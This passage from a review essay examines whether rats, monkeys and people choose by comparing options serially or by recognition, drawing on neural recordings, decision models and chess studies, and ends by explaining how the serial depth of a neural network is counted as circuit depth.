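A model can reproduce human response times even if the brain uses different steps. Suppose people take 550 milliseconds to choose among three options, excluding the time to see them and respond. Soar can match this with 11 cycles of look-ahead, while ACT-R can match it without comparing any options, using two rules and a single 450-millisecond retrieval. If *F* is one second, the retrieved chunk needs an activation of only 0.8.

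Testing people with different numbers of options would help but wouldn't settle the question, because both models can predict slower choices when there are more options. Soar's look-ahead adds 150 milliseconds per option, and a single retrieval in ACT-R can also slow down as options are added, as it can with Sternberg's digits. The exact shape of the increase might still distinguish the two models, unless the modeller can adjust ACT-R's activations to fit it.

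An architecture limits this freedom by keeping its basic cycle the same for every task. A model is more convincing if it predicts the results of a new experiment with settings from an old one. But the modeller still writes the rules for each task, and can write seven rules that compare options one by one or a single rule that recognises the answer, depending on which they believe people do.

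## Do neurons represent alternatives one after another?

Researchers can use recordings from neurons to tell which options the brain represents before a choice, and in what order. This can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same response times. Most of the relevant recordings come from rats choosing between two paths and monkeys choosing between two pictures.

### Two paths in alternate cycles

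In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats running through a W-shaped maze. The central arm led to a fork, and the rats earned sweetened milk by alternating between the left and right arms. They had to choose from memory, without a cue.

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. If cells for the left arm of a maze fire while the rat is still in the central arm, the hippocampus is representing a place the rat has not reached. If the rat then turns right, the hippocampus has represented a place the rat did not visit on that run.

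To read out the represented location, Kay and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to all the spikes (the electrical pulses of neurons) in windows of 20 milliseconds:

P(location | spikes) = *c* × P(spikes | location) × P(location)

The first term on the right, *c*, makes the probabilities add up to one. The second comes from how the neurons fire at each location in the rest of the 15-minute recording. The third is the probability of each location before counting the new spikes. If the two side arms were the only possible locations and were equally likely beforehand, and the new spikes were three times as likely in the left arm, the decoder would give the left arm a probability of 75%.

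Seven of the rats had enough cells for the decoder. As they approached the fork, the decoded location sometimes jumped ahead into the left arm in one theta cycle, into the right arm in the next, and then back to the left. Each cycle lasted about 125 milliseconds. Neural activity mostly represented the rat's current location in the first half of a cycle and the arm ahead in the second half, so it represented each arm for only around 60 milliseconds at a time.

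Kay and colleagues counted a period as alternation if the represented arm changed on every cycle for at least four cycles, or about half a second. Random activity would often meet this criterion, since one in eight sequences of four cycles would alternate throughout if each cycle were a coin toss between left and right. They therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. Only 0.34% of the shuffles had at least as much alternation as the real data. They identified 141 periods of alternation, of which 93 were also unlikely to be chance when tested individually.

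"Constant" in the title describes how regular the cycling was within a period, not how often such periods occurred. The seven rats made 1,683 runs out to a side arm, and at most about 8% of those runs contained one of the 141 detected periods. The true share could be higher, since the electrodes picked up only a small part of the hippocampus's activity. Among pairs of cells, 8–9% showed regular alternation.

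The alternation meets the first test for search, because the hippocampus represented both arms before the rat chose. But the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take, and it contained no value for either arm. The same neurons also switched between the rat's current heading and the opposite one, sometimes on every half-cycle. The rat was running towards the fork to get milk, so it probably wasn't considering turning round each time this happened.

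### Alternation without evaluation

Two computer models produce similar alternation without giving either arm a value. In one, Chu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession*, simulated place cells that excite their neighbours and form a single bump of activity, which represents one location. Input from the senses holds the bump near the animal, while adaptation pushes it away, because cells that have just been active become harder to excite. The adaptation *V* of a cell follows

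τᵥ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *mU*

where *U* is the input to the cell, *m* is the strength of adaptation and τᵥ is a time constant much longer than the one for firing. *V* therefore builds up slowly while the cell is active and fades slowly afterwards. If the bump has just swept into the left arm, the cells for that arm are still adapted when the next sweep starts, which gives the right arm an advantage. The bump alternates because its cells tire, whatever food the arms contain.

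*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) traces the alternation to the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus. Vollan and colleagues had already found that activity there sweeps ahead of the animal, slightly left in one cycle and slightly right in the next. This happens even when rats forage in the open, and researchers have also seen it during sleep.

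In the simulation, each sweep travels at 8 metres a second for 50 milliseconds, at an angle of 20 degrees to the animal's heading, regardless of the maze walls. It ends about 40 centimetres ahead and 14 centimetres to one side. Near a fork, a point 14 centimetres to the left of the central arm falls in or near the left arm, so place cells for the left arm fire. A decoder that allows only locations on the track then outputs a path into the left arm, followed one cycle later by a path into the right arm.

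Nakano and colleagues then analysed simultaneous recordings from the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus of animals on a similar maze. The two regions alternated together, and the entorhinal cortex led. The alternation also occurred when the animals were returning from the side arms and at corners where they could turn only one way, so it cannot depend on having a choice.

Kay and colleagues had found that single cells skipped alternate cycles more often when rats were approaching the fork than when they were running back down the central arm. They measured this with an index that runs from −1 (firing only on adjacent cycles) to 1 (firing only on every other cycle). Its median in one part of the hippocampus was 0.05 before the choice and −0.16 afterwards. An upcoming choice may strengthen the alternation. Or the sweeps may alternate between left and right just as much on the way back, but activate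 fewer cells that fire only during left sweeps or only during right sweeps, because the rat has no pair of arms ahead of it.

An automatic rhythm could still be useful for making decisions if it supplied the alternatives and another region evaluated them. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) reviews evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control decisions, also represents different future paths in alternating theta cycles. A more direct test would be to disrupt only the cycles that represent one arm and see whether the rat then chooses that arm less often. The group that discovered the alternation later suggested, in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022), that such activity may represent possibilities in general, including ones that are not part of a plan.

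It is also unclear whether human brains alternate in this way. Kay and colleagues note that the theta rhythm does not seem to run continuously in people, monkeys or bats as it does in a moving rat. Senior author Loren Frank discussed similar cycling in humans only as a possibility when HHMI, a research institute that funded the work, announced the results. In 2025, Seeber and colleagues reported that people with electrodes implanted near the hippocampus showed theta in intermittent bursts, both when they walked a route and when they imagined walking it. The participants were told which routes to follow, so the experiment did not test whether theta cycles separate rival options.

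### When rats stop to look both ways

Rats sometimes pause at a fork and turn back and forth between the paths before choosing one. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the animal seems to try out the options without going anywhere. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that, during such pauses, activity in the rat hippocampus represented positions ahead of the animal, first along one path and then along the other. Kay and colleagues found a similar alternation, but often in rats running at speed without any head movements, so a rat doesn't have to stop to represent both paths.

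If rats use these pauses to evaluate the paths, some part of the brain should represent what each path leads to. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, looked for such activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to rewards. Four rats ran through a maze to a final fork. Depending on the rule, food was on the left, on the right, or on the side the rat had not visited last. In the recording sessions, the rule changed without warning after about 20 minutes. Steiner and Redish measured how much the rat changed direction during each pass through the fork and counted the pass as vicarious trial and error if the total was at least half a standard deviation above the session's average.

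Some orbitofrontal cells fired mainly when the rats were getting food, so activity in these cells at the fork could indicate that the rat was anticipating a reward. This activity rose just after a rat turned from one side to the other, which does not fit well with the idea that rats evaluate both paths and then choose. Steiner and Redish interpret it as an expectation that follows the rat's decision to act.

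Their measure also combined the signals for all four feeding sites, two on each side, so it could not show whether the rat valued one path more than the other. Each decoding step covered 250 milliseconds, or about two theta cycles, so it would have blurred any alternation between cycles.

The signals were more specific when a rat had made a mistake and found no food. Orbitofrontal activity representing the reward at that site fell, and then activity representing the reward on the other side rose. The rat brain can therefore represent the outcome of a specific alternative, though here it did so after the choice.

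### Switching between values in monkeys

Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, found that when monkeys chose between two pictures, their orbitofrontal activity switched back and forth between the values of the two pictures before the choice. The monkeys had learned to associate pictures with rewards of different sizes. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the activity that went with each value when only one picture was on the screen, then applied it to trials with two pictures.

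The monkey tended to decide quickly when the neural activity mostly represented the option it went on to choose, and more slowly when the activity kept returning to the other option. This switching is stronger evidence that the brain is evaluating options than the alternation in the rat hippocampus, because the decoded states reflect what each option is worth.

In *Prefrontal and Subcortical Dynamics of Value-Based Decision Making*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Balewski reports that the switching in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted choices. But the region did not represent the chosen option more and more as the decision approached, as it should if it gradually settled on a winner. She therefore proposed that another region adds up the values over time. Balewski, Elston and colleagues later found a candidate in the anterior cingulate cortex, where neurons that encode the coming response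 increased their firing throughout the decision. The values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex influenced this increase.

Other experiments suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in the comparison itself. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), monkeys saw two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values, which they would not do if they registered only the value of the current option.

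In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that weak electrical currents in this region disrupted the comparison without changing how the monkeys valued each offer. This partly meets the third test, that the comparison affects the choice. But the current affects many neurons at once, so it does not isolate the effect of switching between options. To show that switching matters, researchers would need to prolong the moments when the brain represents one option and see whether the monkey chooses it more often.

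### How looking can drive a comparison

Switching between options might influence the choice without determining it, if each visit to an option adds evidence in its favour. Ian Krajbich, Antonio Rangel and their colleagues built this idea into the attentional drift-diffusion model. They first tested it on hungry students, who rated how much they liked each snack and then chose between two at a time while a camera tracked their eyes.

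The model keeps a running score *V*, which starts at zero. The student picks the left snack if it reaches 1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. While the student looks at the left snack, the score changes every millisecond by

*d*(*r*_left − θ*r*_right) + noise

and while they look at the right snack, it changes by

*d*(θ*r*_left − *r*_right) + noise

Here, *r* is the rating of a snack, *d* sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of the snack the student isn't looking at. If θ were 1, it would not matter where the student looked. The best fit had θ at about 0.3, *d* at 0.0002, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond.

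If the left snack is rated 5 and the right snack 4, looking at the left one raises the score by an average of 0.00076 per millisecond, and looking at the right one lowers it by 0.0005. After 400 milliseconds on each, the score has moved an average of 0.104 towards the better snack. But if the student looks at the left for 300 milliseconds and the right for 600, it moves an average of 0.072 towards the worse one. The noise over those 900 milliseconds has a standard deviation of 0.6, so these small movements only change how likely the student is to choose each snack.

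In 2011, Krajbich and Rangel extended their model to three snacks by giving each snack its own total. The total for the snack the person is looking at grows at the full rate *dr*, while the other two grow at θ*dr*, all with noise. A snack's lead is its total minus the highest rival total, and the person chooses a snack when its lead reaches 1. With the settings from the two-snack experiment, the model accurately predicted how looking, choices and response times were related when people chose among three.

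In the parallel race described earlier, a snack with a total of 1.2 would already have been chosen. Here, it isn't chosen yet if another snack's total is 0.9, so the comparison directly affects the choice.

People may also look longer at a snack because they already prefer it, so Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) controlled how long each item stayed on the screen. People became somewhat more likely to choose an appealing snack when they saw it for longer, and less likely to choose an unappealing one. Both effects fit the model, in which attention increases the weight of an item's value, whether good or bad.

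Recordings from monkeys also link looking to evaluation. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), two macaques saw two risky offers, one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. After the offers disappeared, the monkeys kept looking at the places where the offers had been. When a monkey looked at one of these places, its orbitofrontal neurons represented the value of the offer that had appeared there, even if it was not the latest one. The longer the monkey looked at a place, the more likely it was to choose that offer.

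Attention can shift without eye movement. *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports that orbitofrontal activity encodes the value of whichever item has the monkey's attention. The researchers speculate that the brain evaluates items one after another and that other regions compare them.

The drift-diffusion model takes the value of each option as given. This is reasonable for choices between snacks, since people already know roughly how each snack tastes. But chess players have to work out what a move leads to before they have a value to compare.

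### Deciding when to imagine a route

In their 2024 paper, *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar describe a neural network that learns to find a goal in small mazes. At each step, the network can either move or produce a rollout, a simulated sequence of moves that it would be likely to make from its current position. The rollout ends when it reaches the goal or becomes too long. The network then receives the rollout as input and either moves or produces another.

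In the model, a physical move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout, or imagined route, takes 120. The network has a fixed amount of time in each maze and earns a reward every time it reaches the goal. It therefore learns to imagine routes only when they are likely to save more time than they take, without being programmed to think for longer at difficult points.

People who solved the same kind of maze paused for longer when they were further from the goal. The network produced more rollouts in these situations, although Jensen and colleagues had not trained it on human response times. This match supports the idea that people think for longer when thinking is more useful, but it does not establish that they imagine routes during the pauses. Some other slow process could also take longer when the goal is far away.

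The rollouts resemble replay, in which place cells in a resting or paused rat fire in rapid sequences that trace a path. Jensen and colleagues compared the network with earlier recordings of rats in a maze whose barriers changed. Both the replays and the rollouts tended to go around barriers and towards the goal, and were related to where the animal or network went next.

Researchers can see how a rollout, or imagined path, affects the network's choice. A rollout that reaches the goal makes the network more likely to take the first step of that path, while one that fails makes that step less likely. If the network moves after one successful rollout, it has looked ahead along a single path. Several rollouts in different directions come closer to search, because their results all affect the same choice. But the network doesn't have to keep a scored list of routes, and it can choose a path that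 reaches the goal even if that path isn't the best of several.

### Beyond two options

| | Several alternatives? | An evaluation for each? | Does comparison affect the choice? | What grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta cycles in rats | Yes | None found | No evidence of comparison | Not tested |
| Orbitofrontal switching in monkeys | Yes, two | Yes | Probably, but nobody has manipulated the switching alone | Slower choices with more switching; number of options not tested |
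| Attentional drift-diffusion model | Two or three | Yes, from ratings | Yes, by design | Time, if people look at every option |
| Network with rollouts | One path per rollout | Whether the path reaches the goal | Rollouts shift the choice without an explicit comparison | Time, with each rollout |

Most of the recordings involve only two options, which limits what an analysis can find. Kay and colleagues assigned each theta cycle to the arm with the higher decoded probability. If a cycle contained strong activity for the left arm and weak activity for the right, they counted it as left. Their method for classifying pairs of cells also assumed a left-right-left-right pattern, although they acknowledge that longer patterns with three or more alternatives could exist.

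Rats in an open space have many more possible paths. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (Ujfalussy and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings from four rats searching for food in a square arena two metres wide with 36 food wells. The study tested whether the hippocampus represents many possible paths at once or a different path in each theta cycle.

Ujfalussy and colleagues simulated place cells under four coding schemes. In two, the neurons jointly represented a whole range of possible locations at once. In the third, each cycle represented one path drawn at random from the possibilities, and in the fourth, each cycle represented the single most likely path. The random draws fitted the recordings best, and the team found no evidence that the neurons represented the whole range at any one moment. Successive paths also tended to veer to opposite sides of the rat's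 actual route, so a few cycles covered more of the possibilities than independent draws would.

This extends the evidence for serial representation beyond a fork, but it doesn't show that rats evaluate each path. Sweeps that automatically alternate between left and right would also put successive paths on opposite sides, so they could produce part of this pattern.

At one option per theta cycle and eight cycles per second, a rat could represent each of two paths four times in a second, or each of eight paths once. To choose among 30 options in one second, a brain would have to leave most of them out, handle several in each cycle or use a faster process.

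## What do people do with only seconds to choose?

A chess player often has about 30 legal moves, but people rarely consider that many options for any decision. In a 2019 review, Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman concluded that only a few possible actions come to mind by default, mostly ones that are likely and generally valuable.

Soar's one-move look-ahead would need 4.6 seconds to compare 30 moves but 0.55 seconds to compare three. Someone with a few seconds could therefore still search if another process had already picked those three moves.

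Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, found in eight experiments that options come to mind mainly because they have been good in general, and that people then choose among them by how good each one is for the task at hand. For example, someone cooking for a guest who avoids dairy might think of pizza first and then reject it. People can therefore combine recognition with search, but they can't choose a good option that never comes to mind.

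### The first option that comes to mind

According to some accounts of expertise, including Klein's recognition-primed decision model, experts seldom need a list of options. Klein claims that they have met so many similar situations that the first action they consider is usually a good one.

In 2003, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed a similar rule called "take the first". They showed handball players videos of an attack, froze the picture and asked for the first option that came to mind. The players then listed other options and picked the one they thought best. Their first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, so a player with no time to think further would often lose little.

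Recognition works less well in unusual situations. Vidulich and Tsang discuss the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 flight hours between them but did not recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits. Other researchers have suggested that practising typical events leaves pilots poorly prepared for unusual ones.

### Grandmasters with 7.5 seconds a move

If experts mainly rely on recognition, cutting their thinking time should hardly affect their decisions. Vidulich and Tsang tested this with 20 grandmasters who had played both standard chess, with an average of three minutes a move, and blitz chess, with 7.5 seconds, at a Dutch tournament in 1998 or 1999. They compared 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents. A chess program measured how much worse each move was, in pawns, than the best one it could find.

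The average loss per move, or "expected blunder per move", rose from 0.20 pawns in standard games to 0.38 in blitz. In blitz, players made errors on 27% of moves instead of 20%, and the average error grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. Eighteen of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz.

The same figures show that grandmasters play well in a few seconds. The program found no improvement on 73% of the blitz moves it scored. But 7.5 seconds is an average, so players could move instantly in easy positions and save time for hard ones. They could also think during their opponent's turn.

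Burns had come to the opposite conclusion from other blitz tournaments, with five minutes per game. Players' rankings in blitz accounted for 64–81% of the variation in their rankings at slower chess, and he inferred that differences in skill depend largely on fast processes. However, blitz could make everyone's moves worse by a similar amount without changing the rankings. Some blitz moves may also involve search, since Chang and Lane found that strong players spend considerable time on certain moves even in very fast games.

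Researchers also disagree about how large a drop in performance has to be to count as evidence against recognition. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied world champion Garry Kasparov when he played several strong opponents at once, which left him less time for each. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, which they considered a small loss. But a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, and critics calculated that the lower rating would have put Kasparov around 60th in the world.

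Vidulich and Tsang looked at 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The champions spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20 but less than two on moves 36 to 40, and they made more errors as the deadline approached. After move 40, when they received more time, they slowed down and made fewer errors.

In most parts of the game, moves that took less than a minute had a lower expected blunder than slower moves, probably because players moved quickly when the position was easy. Fast moves were worse only in the last five moves before the deadline, when players often had to hurry.

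Extra time helps grandmasters, but we can't tell from these results how they use it. A player who checks a single plan more carefully would also make fewer mistakes, and Klein's model includes such a check.

Moxley and colleagues observed how chess players choose moves more directly, by asking them to think aloud. The players had five minutes for each position, and the researchers compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Overall, the two were the same only 45% of the time. In easy positions, stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time and weaker players 50%, but in difficult positions both groups kept it only about a quarter of the time. The final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions.

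"Take the first" therefore describes strong players fairly well in easy positions but not in hard ones. Players who changed their minds must have considered at least two moves, though they may have judged each separately, as in Klein's model, rather than comparing them. Five minutes is also 40 times as long as the average blitz move, so players may change their minds much less often in blitz.

### When it is worth stopping to think

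Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games to find out when players think for longer. They used a chess program to estimate how much a player could gain by calculating in each position. The program first chose a move by looking one step ahead, then looked 15 steps ahead to judge that move and find the best one. The benefit of computation is

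*U*(best move) − *U*(move chosen by looking one step ahead)

where *U* is the chance of winning according to the deeper search. If the obvious move gives a 50% chance of winning and the best move gives 70%, the benefit is 0.2. If the obvious move is already the best one, the benefit is zero.

In all 11 time settings, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player and by 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes per player. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, but the difference was modest.

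A player cannot know the exact benefit of a calculation before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit. It is high when several moves seem about equally good and further calculation could change which one seems best. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than actual benefit did. Players took longer in such positions even when the obvious move turned out to be right.

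Players should behave this way if they compare rival moves, but this is not direct evidence that they do. A player might instead have learned that certain kinds of position are dangerous and slow down whenever one appears. Russek and colleagues make no claim about how players estimate the benefit.

Sezener and colleagues apply a similar tradeoff to each step of planning. In their model, a person plans one step further only if the expected improvement in their choice is greater than the average reward they earn in the time a step takes. Someone who earns two points a second and needs 0.1 seconds for a step would take it only if they expected it to improve the choice by more than 0.2 points. They would not spend time on information that could not change the choice.

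### Planning less far ahead

People can also save time by looking less far ahead and using past experience to judge the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". A person who plans *k* steps ahead values an action at

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*k*−1)*r*₍*k*−1₎ + γ^*k* *Q*_habit

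Each *r* is a reward the person foresees, γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and *Q*_habit is the value, learned from past experience, of whatever comes next. When *k* is zero, the person acts purely from habit.

In the experiment, people made two choices in a row and ended up in one of four places, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and to a rare one otherwise. The reward moved about every five trials. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds.

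Keramati and colleagues inferred how far people planned from whether they repeated their first choice after winning a reward:

| Results of the two choices on the rewarded trial | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Uses habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual, then rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, then usual | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
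| Rare, then rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

In the second row, for example, the person reached the reward through a rare result of the second choice. Someone who plans both steps switches to the other first choice, because it is now the better route to the same place. Someone who plans only one step repeats the first choice, aiming for the halfway point that led to a reward last time.

People in both groups mixed two-step and one-step planning, and the group with less time relied less on two-step planning. People under time pressure showed more one-step planning after rewarded trials, but not after unrewarded ones. Neither group seemed to make the first choice purely from habit.

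At Soar's rate of three cycles per position and one per choice point, a program would need at least 21 cycles, or just over a second, to examine both steps. Looking only one step ahead would take eight cycles, or 0.4 seconds. These counts ignore the rare results, but they fit the finding that people plan less far ahead when they have only 0.7 seconds. People in that group still did some two-step planning, but they may have done it in advance, since they had seen where the reward was and it usually stayed there.

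People can also fall back on well-practised responses when time is very short. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised pressing one of four keys for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials and the other for about 40. Both groups then had to learn new keys for two of the images. When they had little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. The difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

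### More depth without better play

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far ahead people plan in a game simpler than chess by fitting a search model to their moves. Players took turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row won.

The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, then repeatedly extends the line of play that looks best for both sides. Suppose one move scores 2.3 and another 1.8. The model examines the opponent's replies to the first move, and one lowers its score to 0.3, so the model turns to the second move. It also discards moves that look bad and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The model meets all four tests for search because it compares moves by the positions they lead to and takes longer when it examines more of them.

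Planning depth is the number of moves in the best line the model has found when it stops searching. Over five practice sessions, the planning depth of 30 people rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They also played faster, so the extra depth did not come from taking more time.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates this result to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead. Practice could improve both together. Russek and colleagues mention the argument that experts can search deeper because they remember larger groups of pieces as single units.

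In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth increased with the time limit, as in the experiment with rewards, but people did not play better. This may be because, according to the model, they seemed to overlook more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further.

The grandmasters did play better with more time, but they had 24 times as long per move in their slow games as in blitz. The longest time limit here was only four times the shortest, which may have been too small a difference to improve play. The results may also differ because calculating for longer helps more in chess.

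How far ahead people plan depends on the problem as well as on the time available. In Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, 65 people using a phone had 60 seconds to trace a path that collected every gem in a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some grids could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. People's first attempts mostly resembled those of a program that looked just far enough ahead to solve the problem. Each attempt was a single path, so we can't tell from it how many other paths the person considered.

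### Playing a game for the first time

Chess experts can draw on thousands of games, which makes it hard to tell how much they search and how much they rely on recognition. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had more than 1,000 people judge or play games from a set of 121, almost all new to the participants. In each game, players placed pieces on a grid and tried to make a line of a certain length or, in some versions, to avoid making one.

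The researchers' model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It gives every empty square a score of

2^*n*₁ + 2^*n*₂ + 2^(1−ξ)

Here, *n*₁ is the length of the line the player would make by moving to the square, and *n*₂ is the length of the line the opponent would make there, minus 0.5. The last term favours squares near the centre, and ξ is the square's distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. The model adds 1 to *n*₁ if the player would win by moving there, and does not subtract the 0.5 from *n*₂ if the opponent would win there.

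Suppose five in a row wins, and two squares are equally far from the centre. One would extend the player's own line to three, and the other would stop the opponent from doing the same. Leaving out the centre term, which is the same for both, the first scores about 8.7 and the second about 6.7. Under the softmax formula, the model is then about eight times as likely to extend its own line as to block the opponent's.

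This is search, but only one move deep. The model scores each square by what the move would achieve, then compares the scores to choose one. It does not evaluate the opponent's possible replies.

The model estimates whether a game is fair by simulating a few games against itself and averaging the results. If the first player wins three out of six, loses one and draws two, the first player's expected payoff is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. The model's payoffs explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, close to the 82% that the researchers thought was the most any model could explain. A version that searched more deeply explained 65%, and one that played at random explained 47%.

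The researchers chose six imagined games because that number reproduced how much people disagreed. People who each imagined hundreds of games would reach nearly the same estimate, while estimates based on one or two games would vary widely. Other research also suggests that people base many judgements on a few mental samples. But people may disagree for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the rules, so the spread of their answers is only indirect evidence of how many games they imagined. When the researchers allowed imagined games to end early, the best fit was closer to four games.

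"Fast" in the paper's title refers to the small amount of computation, since nobody had to answer quickly. People had to think about each game for at least 60 seconds before judging it, which is enough time to imagine six games of ten moves each at one second per move. They could also try out moves on a practice board, and they had no time limit on their turns when they played one another. The results therefore suggest that beginners look only a short way ahead even when they have time to look further, but they don't show what beginners do under time pressure.

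The Intuitive Gamer also predicted moves in real games better than the other models. On average, it gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model gave it, and about twice the probability it would have under random play. These ratios would probably be larger if the researchers had not mixed some random moves into every model's predictions. Still, much of what people did remained unpredictable. Deeper models did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer towards the end of a game, when fewer squares were left to consider.

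### A search of 636 iterations

The deeper model, which Collins and colleagues call the Expert Gamer, runs 636 search iterations before every move and looks about five moves ahead. They took the iteration count from the average value that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to experienced players. If a person needed one 50-millisecond cognitive cycle per iteration, each move would take 31.8 seconds.

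| Task | Time per move or response | Cycles of 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice task, short limit | 0.7 s | 14 |
| Two-choice task, long limit | 2 s | 40 |
| Four-in-a-row, shortest limit | 5 s | 100 |
| Blitz chess, average | 7.5 s | 150 |
| Four-in-a-row, longest limit | 20 s | 400 |
| Expert Gamer | 31.8 s | 636 |
| Standard chess, average | 180 s | 3,600 |

Someone who took one cycle per iteration could not finish within any of the four-in-a-row time limits or in an average blitz move. One cycle per iteration is a generous assumption, because the model scores every legal move from a position in each iteration. If each of 30 empty squares took its own cycle, a move would take about 16 minutes. A player without a time limit could spend 32 seconds on a difficult move, but the search would fit in that time only if the brain scored all 30 squares in parallel.

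But people may need far fewer than 636 iterations. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice is settled. To predict how long people took, they added a rule that ends the search when more iterations are unlikely to change the move.

A model can therefore predict people's choices well even if it computes much more than they do, or computes the same amount in a different way. The Intuitive Gamer scores every empty square, but someone who simply noticed an unfinished line and extended it would often choose the same square. A good fit shows that people respond to the features in the model, such as long lines and threats, and a better fit than a rival model's is evidence against that rival. Neither result shows that people compute a score for each option.

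Collins and colleagues note that their deeper model has not been tested on expert players. The model searches further ahead than the Intuitive Gamer and also evaluates positions in a more complicated way, so its poorer fit can't be attributed to depth alone. But removing only the Intuitive Gamer's depth limit also worsened its predictions of people's fairness judgements, which is better evidence that beginners look only a short way ahead when they judge a game.

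Response times and eye movements can test a model's steps more directly than choices can. The search model of van Opheusden and colleagues predicted people's response times with an average correlation of 0.35, and where ten people looked on the board with an average correlation of 0.54. The model's search covered many of the squares that people looked at, partly because some of its lines ran up to seven moves deep. This supports the idea that people examine future moves in this game. But the researchers averaged each person's gaze over the whole turn, so the match does not show that people considered moves in the model's order or compared the moves' values.

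## How many serial steps are in one forward pass, and what can they compute?

A transformer's layer count is only a rough measure of its serial depth, because each layer performs several operations in sequence and it is unclear which of them should count as separate layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by breaking the network into simple arithmetic operations and counting those.

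### The longest path between two tokens

They treat the network as a circuit, in which wires carry numbers and each gate performs one operation. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate took one clock tick and started as soon as its inputs were ready, the depth would be the number of ticks until the answer.

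Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth, or number of serial steps, of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. All four units do this simultaneously, so the layer takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four outputs of the first layer by four weights (one step), adds the results in pairs and then adds the two subtotals (two steps), and applies the function (one step). The output unit multiplies in one step and adds in two. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

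Adding *n* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps, the same number as the knockout among *n* options in the parallel search described earlier. Widening a layer from four units to a thousand therefore increases the number of steps in each sum from two to only ten.

Different circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers construct a circuit that works and report its depth as an upper bound. They also have to limit the number of gates, because otherwise a shallow circuit could replace a deep calculation with an enormous lookup table that has an answer for every possible input. Such a table would be an extreme case of recognition, because it would give answers without evaluating anything.

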